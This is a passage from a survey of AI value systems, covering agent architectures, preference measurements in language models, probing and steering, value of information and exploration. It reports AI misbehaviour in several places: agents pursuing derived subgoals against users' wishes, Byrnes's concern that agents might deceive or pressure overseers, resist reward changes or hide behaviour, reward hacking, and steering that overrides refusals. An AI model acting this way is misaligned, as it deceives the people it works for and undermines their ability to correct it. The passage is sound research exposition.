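NARS needed separate rules for avoidance. Its programmers had usually written "avoid being hurt" as the goal "not hurt". Xu describes a system for which pressing a button is followed by no hurt 90% of the time, but by hurt 70% of the time when a light is on. The system infers that pressing is a good way to achieve "not hurt". It therefore presses needlessly when the light is off, and may also press when the light is on, because the 0.9 for "not hurt" outweighs the 0.7 for "hurt". Xu proposes a separate kind of sentence, the anti-goal, which counts against any action that leads to the event it names.

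He tested the remedy on a minimal system in four situations, where it had to act to get food, hold back to get food, act to avoid being hurt, or hold back to avoid being hurt. The system tried actions at random for 80 cycles, then followed its derived goals for another 80, and it chose correctly in all four situations. He built these toy cases to check the logic, so they don't show how the method would work in a large system with thousands of conflicting goals.

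Xu contrasts NARS with reinforcement learning, where an agent picks the action with the highest expected return even if every return is negative. A NARS agent can do nothing when no action has enough support. Xu acknowledges that a designer can also give a reinforcement learner "do nothing" as an option, which makes the difference smaller.

NARS differs more sharply from Goertzel's hierarchy in how it treats subgoals. If a chemist gives NARS the goal of making crystals, it may derive the subgoal of keeping the glassware clean. It then treats clean glassware as an independent goal, and may keep pursuing it after the chemist no longer wants crystals, or even when cleaning interferes with making them. Wang calls this goal alienation. He thinks it is inevitable in an intelligent system with limited resources, and attributes people's enjoyment of art and games to it. He concludes that good original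 goals cannot guarantee good behaviour, and that the system's experience matters just as much.

### A fixed cost and a learned critic

Yann LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, separates the fixed and learned parts of evaluation more strictly. An intrinsic cost module, which learning can't alter, measures how bad the present state is, much as pain or hunger does. A second module, the critic, learns to predict the intrinsic costs that will follow from a state. The agent's memory records past states and the costs that followed, and training adjusts the critic until its predictions match those costs.

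To decide what to do with the vial, the agent proposes sequences of actions, and its world model predicts the resulting states a few steps ahead. The critic estimates the penalties that come after those steps, much like the position score in a chess program. Suppose heating has a penalty of 1 during those steps and the critic predicts another 3 later, because some heated vials char. Cooling also has a penalty of 1, but the critic predicts 5 more because the chemist will still have no crystals. Heating has the lower total, 4 against 6, so the agent heats the vial and then plans again.

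The intrinsic cost can be a weighted sum of several terms, such as damage and low battery. Each term's definition is fixed, but another module, the configurator, changes the weights to suit the task. If the configurator learned to give damage almost no weight, the damage term would offer little protection.

The designer also has to get the fixed part right. LeCun suggests that an intrinsic cost could encourage empathy by responding to joy in nearby people. That requires a program that recognises joy. Soares objected to Hibbard's emotion recogniser because cheap animatronic figures could satisfy it, and the same objection applies here.

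LeCun's paper did not report a working version of the whole design. Later work at Meta concentrated on the world model. The 2025 system V-JEPA 2 could plan a robot arm's movements by comparing predicted results with a picture of the goal, but people supplied the picture, and the system had none of the intrinsic drives LeCun had proposed.

### Agents that set their own tasks

Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023) argue in *Brain in a Vat* that no finite list of tasks can define general intelligence, because there is no point at which completing one more task makes a system generally intelligent. They argue that a generally intelligent agent should also be able to come up with new tasks, and that it needs a value system to drive it to do so. They therefore consider a system that waits to be given a picture of its goal less than generally intelligent.

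They illustrate this with a box of LEGO. The world model contains the bricks and the ways they fit together, which allow a huge number of constructions. The value system selects one of these, such as a castle. The agent then generates a series of tasks, such as finding the next brick, based on how much of the castle it has built.

The laboratory computer, if told to heat the vial, has no reason of its own to look for another task when it finishes. A computer that valued a well-stocked and safe laboratory might notice that crystals were running low, decide to heat the vial, and then order more solvent. Ma and colleagues suggest that people could guide such a machine by aligning its values, without specifying every step.

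The two kinds of agent are less distinct than this suggests. An agent told to "run the laboratory" must also invent most of its tasks, and a NARS agent derives new goals from whatever goals people give it. A value system gives an agent a reason to continue after it has carried out its instructions. Ma and colleagues don't explain how an agent would turn values into tasks or choose between conflicting ones. They also say human values develop through continual interaction with the world, but they propose a predefined value system for machines, and it is unclear how much the machine's values could change.

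*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) proposes building in a model of the emotional systems that mammals share, such as attachment and play, and letting the machine refine its model of human values by observing people. A better starting point should mean fewer mistakes while it learns. The paper gives the example of a domestic robot that recognises the nutritional value of the family pet but not the family's affection for it.

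### Whether reward is enough

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward is enough* (2021) that such elaborate value systems may be unnecessary. They proposed that maximising a reward in a rich environment could be enough to produce perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities. This is a stronger claim than the reward hypothesis, which is that rewards can express any goal. In their example, a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness has to recognise utensils, remember where they are, and persuade children to make less mess.

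In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) replies that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, pets and children. Its designers would have to add constraints to prevent this, and update them whenever the family had a new pet or child. He thinks it absurd to expect a robot to learn by trial and error that it must not kill. Real tasks also involve several conflicting objectives, and somebody has to decide the trade-offs.

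These points count against reward as a way of specifying what people want, but they don't refute the claim about abilities, because a robot that got rid of a whole family would need a great deal of perception and planning. Glukhov also argues against using reward to explain behaviour. Typical innovators can expect little or no financial reward, so a defender of reward maximisation might add personal fulfilment to the reward. But if the defender can keep adding terms until the theory fits, the theory no longer predicts what anyone will do. Silver and colleagues could avoid this problem with machines, since an engineer writes down the reward before training begins.

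In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argued that future agents would learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measurable effects on the world. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. A neural network would choose and combine the measurements, and the user's feedback would adjust the network. The laboratory computer's reward could likewise combine crystal yield with fume readings, and give the fume readings more weight if the chemist complained. Silver and Sutton suggested that this flexibility could improve safety, because people could correct a badly chosen reward before the agent did serious damage.

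AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, learned to prove mathematical theorems largely from proofs it generated itself. It has an exact check on whether each proof is valid, but no such check exists for whether an agent has improved someone's life.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher on AI safety, responded in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). The choice of reward worries him because he thinks such agents could become very powerful. If the chemist's approval contributes to the reward, a capable agent may learn to deceive or pressure the chemist. It may also have reason to resist changes to its reward, or to hide behaviour that would prompt them. Byrnes assumes only that the reward shapes what the agent comes to want, not that the agent wants reward for its own sake. He thinks human kindness depends on innate social drives that nobody yet knows how to write as a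 reward function.

Silver and Sutton's safeguard works best while people can notice a problem and the agent can't interfere with the correction. Byrnes is concerned with agents that have become too capable for those conditions to hold. Novamente's teachers, who could control its pleasure, would have faced the same difficulty.

| Design | What it evaluates | What is fixed and what is learned | How it settles conflicts |
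|---|---|---|---|
| Novamente (2002) | Satisfaction of a pleasure node | Designers wire in abstract values; teachers train values about life and happiness | All values act on the same node |
| Psi and MicroPsi | How pressing each need is and the chance of satisfying it | Needs are fixed; the agent learns ways to satisfy them | The strongest motive wins, with an advantage for the current one |
| Conversational OpenPsi (2026) | How well each action serves several goals | Designers set the needs and goal weights; the agent learns habits from results | A weighted score, blended with a fast response to urgent needs |
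| NARS (since the 1990s) | Evidence that an event leads to the desired state | People can supply original goals; the system derives further goals and revises its desires | It pools the evidence for and against each event |
| LeCun's design (2022) | Present and predicted cost | Intrinsic cost is fixed; the critic and world model learn | A weighted sum, with weights that depend on the task |
| Task-generating value system (2023) | Possible states of the world | Values are predefined; the agent generates the tasks | Not specified |
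| Era of Experience (2025) | Reward from measurements of the world | The agent's behaviour and the reward function can both change | A neural network combines the measurements, and user feedback adjusts it |

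## Whether language models rank outcomes and act on the ranking

A language model takes a text, gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It has no pleasure node, list of needs or fixed cost module. If the laboratory computer ran on a language model, it would heat the vial whenever the model wrote "heat the vial". Something in the model's training or instructions has to make those words more likely than "cool the vial", but that need not involve comparing crystals with ash.

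### How an action becomes more likely

Developers first train a model to predict text that people wrote. Training raises the probability the model gives to the words that came next, so if most chemists in the text heated their vials, the model will tend to write "heat". Heylighen thinks models absorb human values along with facts in this way. A model can also copy a choice without the reason for it. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), the experimenters told ChatGPT and a Qwen model that two currencies had a one-to-one exchange rate and that people had preferred, for example, 28 units of one to 26 of the other. Those people may have taken the larger sum, which gives no reason to favour either currency. The models' choices still shifted towards the currency that people had taken.

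Next, developers usually train the model on people's judgements of which answers are better. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a simple version of this to change a model's answers to questions with two options, A and B. Training reduces the quantity

$$-p\log P(A)-(1-p)\log P(B)$$

where *p* is the share of a target group that prefers A, and P(A) and P(B) are the model's probabilities of writing each letter. If *p* is 0.8 and the model gives each letter 0.5, the quantity is 0.69. It falls to its minimum of 0.50 when P(A) reaches 0.8. The adjustment acts directly on the probability of writing a letter, and nothing in the formula requires the model to weigh what the letters stand for.

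A larger model simulated the target group, an assembly of United States citizens. Training raised the small model's agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions it had not seen, so it seems to have done more than memorise answer letters. However, all the questions drew on the same 373 outcomes, so almost every outcome in the test had also appeared in training, paired with a different one.

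In reinforcement learning on task success, a program checks each attempt, for instance by running the code the model wrote. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Because the checker compares the outcomes during training, the model may learn only the habits that pass the check, without learning to rank outcomes itself. If the check has a loophole, training also strengthens reward hacking.

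Instructions and other details of the prompt can change how likely a model is to choose each option, without further training. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) offered models a choice that included a premium option and varied the description of the purchase. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose premium when the description suggested pleasure as when it suggested usefulness. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised the rate of premium choices by 36%.

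A language model could compare outcomes internally. To predict what a careful chemist would write, it may have to work out which result the chemist would prefer, and training that rewards task success strengthens any internal calculation that leads to better actions. Researchers have looked for such comparisons by checking whether models' answers are consistent, observing what models do when a choice has consequences, and examining their internal activity.

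### Whether stated preferences are consistent

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and global poverty falling by 10%. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, usually ten times. An algorithm chose which pairs to ask about next, favouring outcomes that seemed close in value or that it had rarely compared.

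They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with a mean *μ* and a variance *σ*². The chance that a language model picks *x* over *y* depends on the gap between their means, measured against their combined spread:

$$z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The standard bell-curve function Φ then converts *z* into a probability. Suppose crystals have a mean of 1 and liquid a mean of 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The square root is then 1, so *z* is 1 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. The fitted model therefore predicts that a language model will choose crystals about 84% of the time.

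Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured how far apart outcomes are in utility by the gambles an agent would accept. Mazeika and colleagues instead used how reliably a model picks one outcome over another. Because this measure is different, they also asked models about gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. As models became more capable, the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its outcomes.

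The other measures of consistency also improved with model size. A model that chose at random between the outcomes in each pair would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. For the largest models in the study, the rate was below 1%. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models.

A utility function can show that someone values two things, but not that she values one for the sake of the other. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a woman who wants a flu vaccination only because she wants to avoid flu. Mazeika and colleagues tested language models for this kind of dependence using 20 scenarios in which two starting states led to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. In larger models, the utilities of the starting states more closely fitted the chances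 of reaching each ending. The fit disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. This suggests that the utilities follow real causes and effects, although a model could also have learned to rate hard work highly from text that praises it, rather than because it makes a promotion more likely.

They also found that GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum later followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's choices often do. This fits less well with a single stable ranking. On such a curve, a sum *V* due in *n* months might be worth *V*/(1 + 0.5*n*) now. An agent with this curve would take $1,000 today over $1,400 in a month, which it would value at $933. If both payments were a year further off, it would value them at about $143 and $187, so it would choose the $1,400. An agent that used the same curve at every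 date would therefore plan to wait for the $1,400, but take the $1,000 when the time came.

### Order, wording and the chance to say "neither"

When asked to choose between two outcomes, some models answer "A" for certain pairs whichever outcome is listed first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, since a model with no preference still has to give an answer. Averaging the answers across both orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predict other choices much better. This is good evidence that models favor a letter mainly when the two outcomes are close in value to them. Because of the averaging, the utilities describe many answers taken together, while a deployed model usually gives one answer to one wording.

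To test the effect of wording, the researchers translated the questions into seven languages, added typing errors, renamed the options, and placed the questions after long software logs. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated across these variations. But the outcomes ranged from receiving $10 to an asteroid strike, and over such a wide range the correlation can stay high even if outcomes with similar utilities switch order.

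*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found much less stability in surveys about cultural values. Reversing the order of the answer scale, or asking for the number of an answer instead of its text, often changed models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Models' apparent preferences among job applicants' cover letters also shifted if the models had to explain their reasoning before rating the letters. A model that answers consistently in one format may therefore answer differently in another.

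The sharpest dispute concerns human lives. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They fitted the utility of saving *N* people from each country with a curve of the form *a* ln *N* + *b* and looked for the numbers at which two curves were level. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate is

$$\frac{N_1}{N_2}=e^{(b_2-b_1)/a}$$

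A rate of ten requires a gap of 2.3*a* between the two values of *b*, and halving that gap would cut the rate to about three. Because the rate depends exponentially on the gap, moderate changes in the fitted utilities produce large changes in the apparent value of a life.

*Randomness, Not Representation* repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o but added a "No preference" option, which the model chose for every pair. Without that option, its choices again favored some countries over others. A defender of the original method can argue that forced choices are meant to reveal slight preferences, and that a model may have learned to call all lives equal regardless of what it would do under pressure. The forced answers alone cannot show that this is the case.

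The question is also ambiguous because it describes both options as observations about the state of the world, so a model could be comparing two pieces of news. A person can be gladder to hear that one stranger recovered than another without being willing to let the second one die. To test the claim about trading lives, researchers need a setup in which the model's answer decides who gets help.

### Whether the preferences predict choices with consequences

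Mazeika and colleagues took a step toward testing whether language models act on their rankings by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is far above chance when there are many paintings, but the choices had no consequences, and in a large minority of cases the models named a different option.

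Other researchers compare what a model endorses in the abstract with what it chooses in a concrete scenario. How well the two match depends heavily on which answers are allowed. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), letting models give a neutral answer to the abstract questions filtered out weak preferences, and the rest matched the forced choices in scenarios much better. When models could stay neutral in the scenarios, many kept answering "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation fell to near zero or below.

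The scenarios in such studies are imaginary, but *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model chose between doing a set number of items and doing twice as many. The work was either tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words, or creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, the models usually chose the smaller number more often for the tedious ones. The difference was larger in more capable models. A general habit of saving effort would not explain it, because that would lead models to choose fewer creative items as well.

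In a second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Such a question would lose about 86% of comparisons with an otherwise similar one. They nearly always preferred "leisure" questions, which the researchers had reconstructed from what models wrote when they were free to write anything. Models also preferred well-written questions, and the leisure questions were machine-written and more polished than the questions they were compared with, which people had typed into a website. This difference in wording could explain part of the preference for leisure questions.

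A third experiment used professional tasks from 44 occupations. Models tended to favour technical and scientific work over real estate. Their rankings of these tasks agreed less than their rankings of questions, with typical rank correlations of 0.5 to 0.6, compared with about 0.79 for questions.

More capable models again had fewer circular preferences. But several models strongly favoured the first or second position. When Wang and colleagues excluded them, the link with capability weakened for questions and was no longer statistically significant for professional tasks. Wang and colleagues prefer to include these models because a choice that depends on position is inconsistent whatever its cause. Mazeika and colleagues would count many of the same choices as indifference. According to Wang and colleagues, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found only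 moderate consistency.

Anthropic has run similar tests on its own models. Its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, include task preferences for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos. Wang and colleagues note that these tests cover one family of models and five features of a task: how harmless, helpful, difficult and urgent it is, and how much agency it gives the model.

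Making a model do the work shows that its choice is more than an opinion about a hypothetical, but not why it made that choice. Many texts contain complaints about tedious work, and a model could repeat the pattern without predicting anything about how the task would go. Wang and colleagues could not tell which stage of training produced the aversion because they had no access to versions of the models from before preference training.

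A model's preference might also fail to influence anything beyond the choice itself. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Wang and colleagues fitted utilities that predicted at least 85% of a model's held-out choices between outcomes. They then asked the model to write something for a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low, if its entry won. They report that offering a higher-ranked outcome had no reliable effect on the quality of the writing. The models may not have believed the sponsor was real, or may already have been writing as well as they could. The result still counts against assuming that a model will work towards whatever it picks in a survey.

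Results from games were mixed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to direct questions to predict their moves in the final round of several games, where no later moves could complicate the choice. The most consistent mismatch between answers and moves concerned how much money the model itself would receive. Mismatches concerning the other player's payoff and the environment varied with the game and the model.

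### Whether an internal value causes the choice

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's internal activity, to predict the fitted utilities. The probes worked better in larger models. Their success shows that the activity contains information about the utilities, but not that the model uses it, because a probe can predict utilities from activity that doesn't affect the model's choices.

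In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which of two tasks to complete. They used these choices to fit a utility to each task, then trained a probe on 4,000 tasks to predict the utilities from each model's internal activations. On new tasks, the probe's predictions had a correlation of about 0.87 with Gemma's utilities and 0.94 with Qwen's. The predictions remained accurate on topics the probe had never seen, and were more accurate than those of a similar probe on a separate program that represents only the meaning of the text.

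The weights of the probe define a direction in the model's internal activity. While Gemma read a pair of tasks, the researchers added this direction to its activity for one task and subtracted it for the other. At the strongest setting, Gemma chose the task with the added direction about 99% of the time. Reversing the signs cut this to about 1%, and a random direction of the same size had no effect. This is much stronger evidence of causation than a probe alone could give, although the steering result covers only Gemma.

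The intervention was necessary because, as results on other subjects show, a direction can separate cases well without having much effect on behaviour. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the directions that best identified truthfulness had little influence on behaviour, while in Gemma a direction that barely separated the two classes still changed what the model did. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied conflicting instructions and likewise found that pushing along the direction that best separated the cases worked poorly. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) found that pushing along a direction associated with incentives changed choices in strategic games only weakly, and only in some types of game. Gemma's preference direction may therefore be unusual in how clearly it both identifies preferences and affects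 choices.

Steering shows that a direction can control a choice, but the model might rely on something else without steering. The direction could also represent readiness to carry out a task rather than how good the task is. In Gemma, steering along this direction overrode refusals of harmful requests, which is consistent with both interpretations. The same probe also separated true statements from false ones, which a broader scale from good to bad would explain better than readiness to carry out a task.

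Gilg and colleagues then told the model to play an evil character. They compared the probe's scores for conversations in which a harmful request was carried out with its scores for harmless versions on the same topic. A positive number means the harmful version scored higher.

| Role | Probe on Gemma | Probe on the text's meaning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Evil character | +1.15 | −1.01 |

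The ranking reversed inside Gemma, but the probe on meaning still scored the harmful version lower. A fixed label for harmful content would not have produced the reversal. Similarly, telling a model "you adore cheese" raised the scores of tasks about cheese, and its choices changed accordingly.

The evil character's preferences had a slightly negative correlation with the assistant's, but the probe trained on the assistant predicted them to some extent (a correlation of 0.24). Steering along the assistant's direction also controlled the choices of all six characters on which the researchers tried it. The transfer was imperfect, and they found no sign of a single set of preferences underlying the characters. This evidence suggests that Gemma has something like a shared scale on which each character places outcomes differently.

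A laboratory computer built on such a model might rank crystals above ash when its instructions describe a careful chemist and reverse the order when they describe a saboteur. The instructions are part of its history, so one utility function over histories could in principle describe both rankings. But that function would have to cover every role the instructions might describe, and measuring the computer's preferences as a careful chemist would do little to predict its preferences as a saboteur.

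## When an experiment is worth its cost to an agent with goals

An agent that can rank outcomes can also work out how much it should give up to learn something. Suppose the laboratory computer has one vial left and two ways to process it. Option A is a routine procedure with a utility of 60. Option B has a utility of 100 if the compound is pure and 0 if it is contaminated, and the computer assigns equal probability to each. B's expected utility is 50, so the computer chooses A.

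Now suppose the computer can first run a purity test that is always right. If the compound is pure, it will choose B and get 100. If not, it will choose A and get 60. These average 80, so the test raises its expected utility by 20. Decision theorists call this increase the value of information, which Ronald Howard analysed in 1966. It is the expected utility of deciding after the observation minus the expected utility of deciding now:

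$$\text{Value}=\sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_a EU(a\mid e_k)\;-\;\max_a EU(a)$$

Here *a* is an action and each *e* is a possible result of the test. The agent can choose a different action for each result in the first term, but must choose one action for all results in the second.

### What a test is worth

A test that is right only 80% of the time is worth less. Half the time the result is "pure", which raises the probability of purity to 0.8 and makes B worth 80. The other half the result is "contaminated", which makes B worth 20, so the computer takes A and gets 60. The average is 70, compared with 60 for taking A without the test, so the test is worth 10.

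If the test is right 60% of the time, a "pure" result makes B worth 60, which is no better than A. The computer loses nothing by taking A whatever the result, so the test has no value.

| Observation | Uncertainty removed, in bits | Expected utility of deciding afterwards | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity test, always right | 1 | 80 | 20 |
| Purity test, right 80% of the time | 0.28 | 70 | 10 |
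| Purity test, right 60% of the time | 0.03 | 60 | 0 |
| Which of eight shelves the vial came from | 3 | 60 | 0 |

The last row assumes that the eight shelves are equally likely and that the shelf is independent of purity. Learning the shelf removes three times as much uncertainty as the perfect purity test, but it can't change the choice between A and B.

The value of a test also depends on what the alternatives pay. If A paid 50 instead of 60, the 60% test would be worth 5, although it would still remove only 0.03 bits. If A paid 95, even the perfect test would be worth only 2.5, because the computer would gain little by switching to B.

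To decide whether to run a test, the agent subtracts the test's cost from its value. If a perfect test is worth 20 and costs 15, and an 80% accurate test is worth 10 and costs 3, the agent should run the less accurate one, for a net gain of 7 rather than 5.

But valuing each test separately can mislead an agent. Suppose the computer can run the 60% test twice, with independent errors. Two "pure" results, which have a probability of 0.26, raise the probability of purity to about 0.69, so B is then worth 69. After any other combination, A is still the better choice. The pair of tests is worth 2.4, although one test alone is worth nothing. If each test costs 1, a computer that looks only one test ahead will run neither. It should instead run the first test and continue only if the result is "pure", which costs 1.5 on average.

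### Why free evidence doesn't hurt

No test in the table has a negative value. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this is true of any free observation, if the agent will use the result rationally. Torsell recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) that Good was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. If a probability is a logical relation between a claim and some evidence, a horse's chance of winning given only its jockey is as correct as its chance given everything known about the race. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to base a bet on the second probability.

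Good's answer was that betting on more evidence has at least as high an expected utility. His proof rests on an inequality:

$$\sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_a EU(a\mid e_k)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_k P(e_k)\,EU(a\mid e_k)$$

The right-hand side is the expected utility of deciding now, since averaging an action's value over all the possible results gives its value before the test. The left-hand side is the expected utility of testing first. An agent that tests first can always ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway, so it can't expect to do worse. It expects to do better unless the same action is best, or tied for best, after every result, as A is for the 60% test.

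Others saw this before Good. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published, and Leonard Savage included one in his 1954 book. Torsell also points to a neglected 1931 paper in which the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson compared the gains of a bettor who has more information with those of one who has less.

The proof assumes that the agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and then maximises expected utility. An agent that will misread the evidence may be better off without it. Suppose a purity test is right 55% of the time, but the computer will treat it as conclusive. After a "pure" result it will choose B, which is worth 55 on average, and after a "contaminated" result it will choose A, which is worth 60. It averages 57.5, less than the 60 it would get by choosing A without the test. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends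 the theorem to agents that learn from uncertain evidence, such as a blurred image that makes it more likely, but not certain, that crystals are present.

The observation also must not change what the actions are worth. If the scanner's light damages the compound, scanning can lower the value of using it. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who can first read a summary that names the villain. The summary would spoil the novel, so the reader is better off choosing without it. One commenter replies that reading a spoiled novel is a different act from reading an unspoiled one. That may be right, but then reading the summary changes which acts are available, and Good's comparison assumes they stay the same.

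Some of Schwarz's other cases involve a predictor. In one, a psychologist puts $1 in whichever of two boxes she thinks a person would take without any evidence. Someone who saw her do it offers the person a note that names the box and is 90% likely to be right. The person can expect to get the dollar without the note, but if they read it, they will follow it and get the dollar only 90% of the time. Schwarz's analysis relies on causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it brings about. Like Newcomb's problem, such cases don't arise with vials, but they could matter to an agent that deals with people who try to predict it.

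### Exploring and exploiting

Often the only way to test an option is to take it, as when AIXI heated the first of two vials partly as an experiment. Suppose the computer has ten vials from one batch. Option A yields 60 for each vial, and option B yields either 100 for every vial or 0 for every vial, with equal probability. Trying B on the first vial has an expected value of 50, which is 10 less than A. But it also reveals which kind of batch this is, so the computer can choose the better option for the remaining vials, which raises the expected value of each from 60 to 80. Trying B first therefore has an expected total of 770, while always taking A gives 600.

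An agent exploits when it takes the option that looks best and explores when it takes another to learn more. Researchers call the choice between them the exploration-exploitation trade-off. An agent needs no separate reward for curiosity if its plans account for how its own beliefs will change. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, say that Bayesian agents make this trade-off optimally, as judged by their own probabilities.

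But an agent that explores optimally in this sense may stop exploring too soon to find the best option. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second either always gives 0, or gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that the second button always gives 0 and 0.25 that it gives 1 from the beginning, and spreads the remaining 0.25 over later starting steps. The agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step and scales the total so that receiving 0.5 forever is worth 0.5.

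If the agent tries the second button once at the start and it works, the agent can press it forever, which is worth 1. If it fails, the agent gets nothing now and can collect 0.5 at every later step, which is worth 0.45. The trial is worth

$$0.25\times1+0.75\times0.45=0.5875$$

This is more than 0.5, so the agent should explore. Now suppose it tries the second button at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the button never pays is now 102/103, so another trial is worth at most

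$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\times1\approx0.455$$

The agent therefore goes back to the first button for good. If the second button starts working at step 500, the agent will earn half of what it could for the rest of its life and never find out. Its choice was still correct given its own probabilities, because a 1% chance of doubling its income didn't justify the cost of checking.

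### A belief the agent never tests

An agent with a bad prior (its starting probabilities) may never explore. Leike and Hutter prove this with what they call a dogmatic prior. They take any policy that a computer could follow, such as "cool every vial", and add a hypothesis that the world behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent ever does anything else.

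Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and cooling the vial brings an average reward of 0.3. The computer gives the disaster hypothesis a probability of 10/11 and its ordinary mixture of programs the remaining 1/11. Even if the ordinary mixture predicted the maximum reward forever after heating, the expected average reward from heating would be only 1/11, or about 0.09. This is less than 0.3, so the computer cools the vial.

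Cooling a thousand vials will leave the computer's probability of disaster at 10/11, because the disaster hypothesis and the ordinary mixture make the same predictions about cooling. The computer will try heating only if its prospects from cooling become so poor that it has almost nothing to lose.

This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which covers evidence the agent believes is free. The computer estimates a 10/11 chance that it would lose everything by running the only experiment that could correct its belief.

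In an example from Leike and Hutter, AIXI predicts a sequence of bits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess. Its prior can give such high probability to losing later rewards if it departs from a certain policy that it never does. AIXI will then stick to the policy even if it gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would get about half of them right. An agent that counts only its next reward avoids this problem, because the possible loss of later rewards doesn't affect its choice.

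They regard the programming languages that produce such priors as unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural one would be. Requiring short translations between the chosen language and some standard language would not exclude the rigged language if the protected policy is simple. With the numbers above, an ordinary program needs at most 4 extra bits to run in the rigged language, and a simple policy keeps the translation in the other direction short too. Somebody would also still have to choose the standard language.

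### Guaranteeing enough exploration

Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting. Because later rewards count for less, the agent has to start exploiting before it has explored much, so it keeps whatever bias it started with. One remedy is to make the agent explore more than it calculates is best.

Researchers judge such agents by asymptotic optimality, which concerns how well an agent does in the long run. An agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy approaches the value of the best possible policy from its current position, with probability 1. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the gap between these values shrinks to zero on average over time, which allows occasional lapses. Because the comparison starts from the agent's current position, an agent that has destroyed its laboratory counts as optimal if nothing it could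 do would improve matters.

Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward more often than the other. An agent that presses the worse button at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on can be weakly optimal, because those steps make up a shrinking share of the total. But it isn't strongly optimal, because it falls short at each of them. An agent that explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t* avoids this problem because its chance of exploring goes to zero, yet it still explores infinitely often.

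That schedule works for two buttons but not for every environment, since in some an important pattern appears so rarely that the agent would miss it. Cohen and colleagues describe three agents that meet the general standard. The first draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. The second, BayesExp, explores whenever the amount it expects to learn exceeds a threshold that falls over time. The third, Inq, is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and it considers expeditions of every length.

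The first two are weakly optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that Inq is strongly optimal, as long as it doesn't become more farsighted as it ages. Leike and Hutter had listed strong optimality as impossible in 2015, but the proof behind that claim covers only agents that never choose at random. In 2019 it was still an open question whether an agent that keeps becoming more farsighted could be strongly optimal.

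These agents would eventually test the dogmatic belief. Inq would heat a vial because its hypotheses predict different results, regardless of how it expected heating to affect its rewards.

### Exploration and irreversible harm

A willingness to try anything is dangerous if some experiments are fatal. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues drop that assumption and prove that, in a sufficiently dangerous world, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

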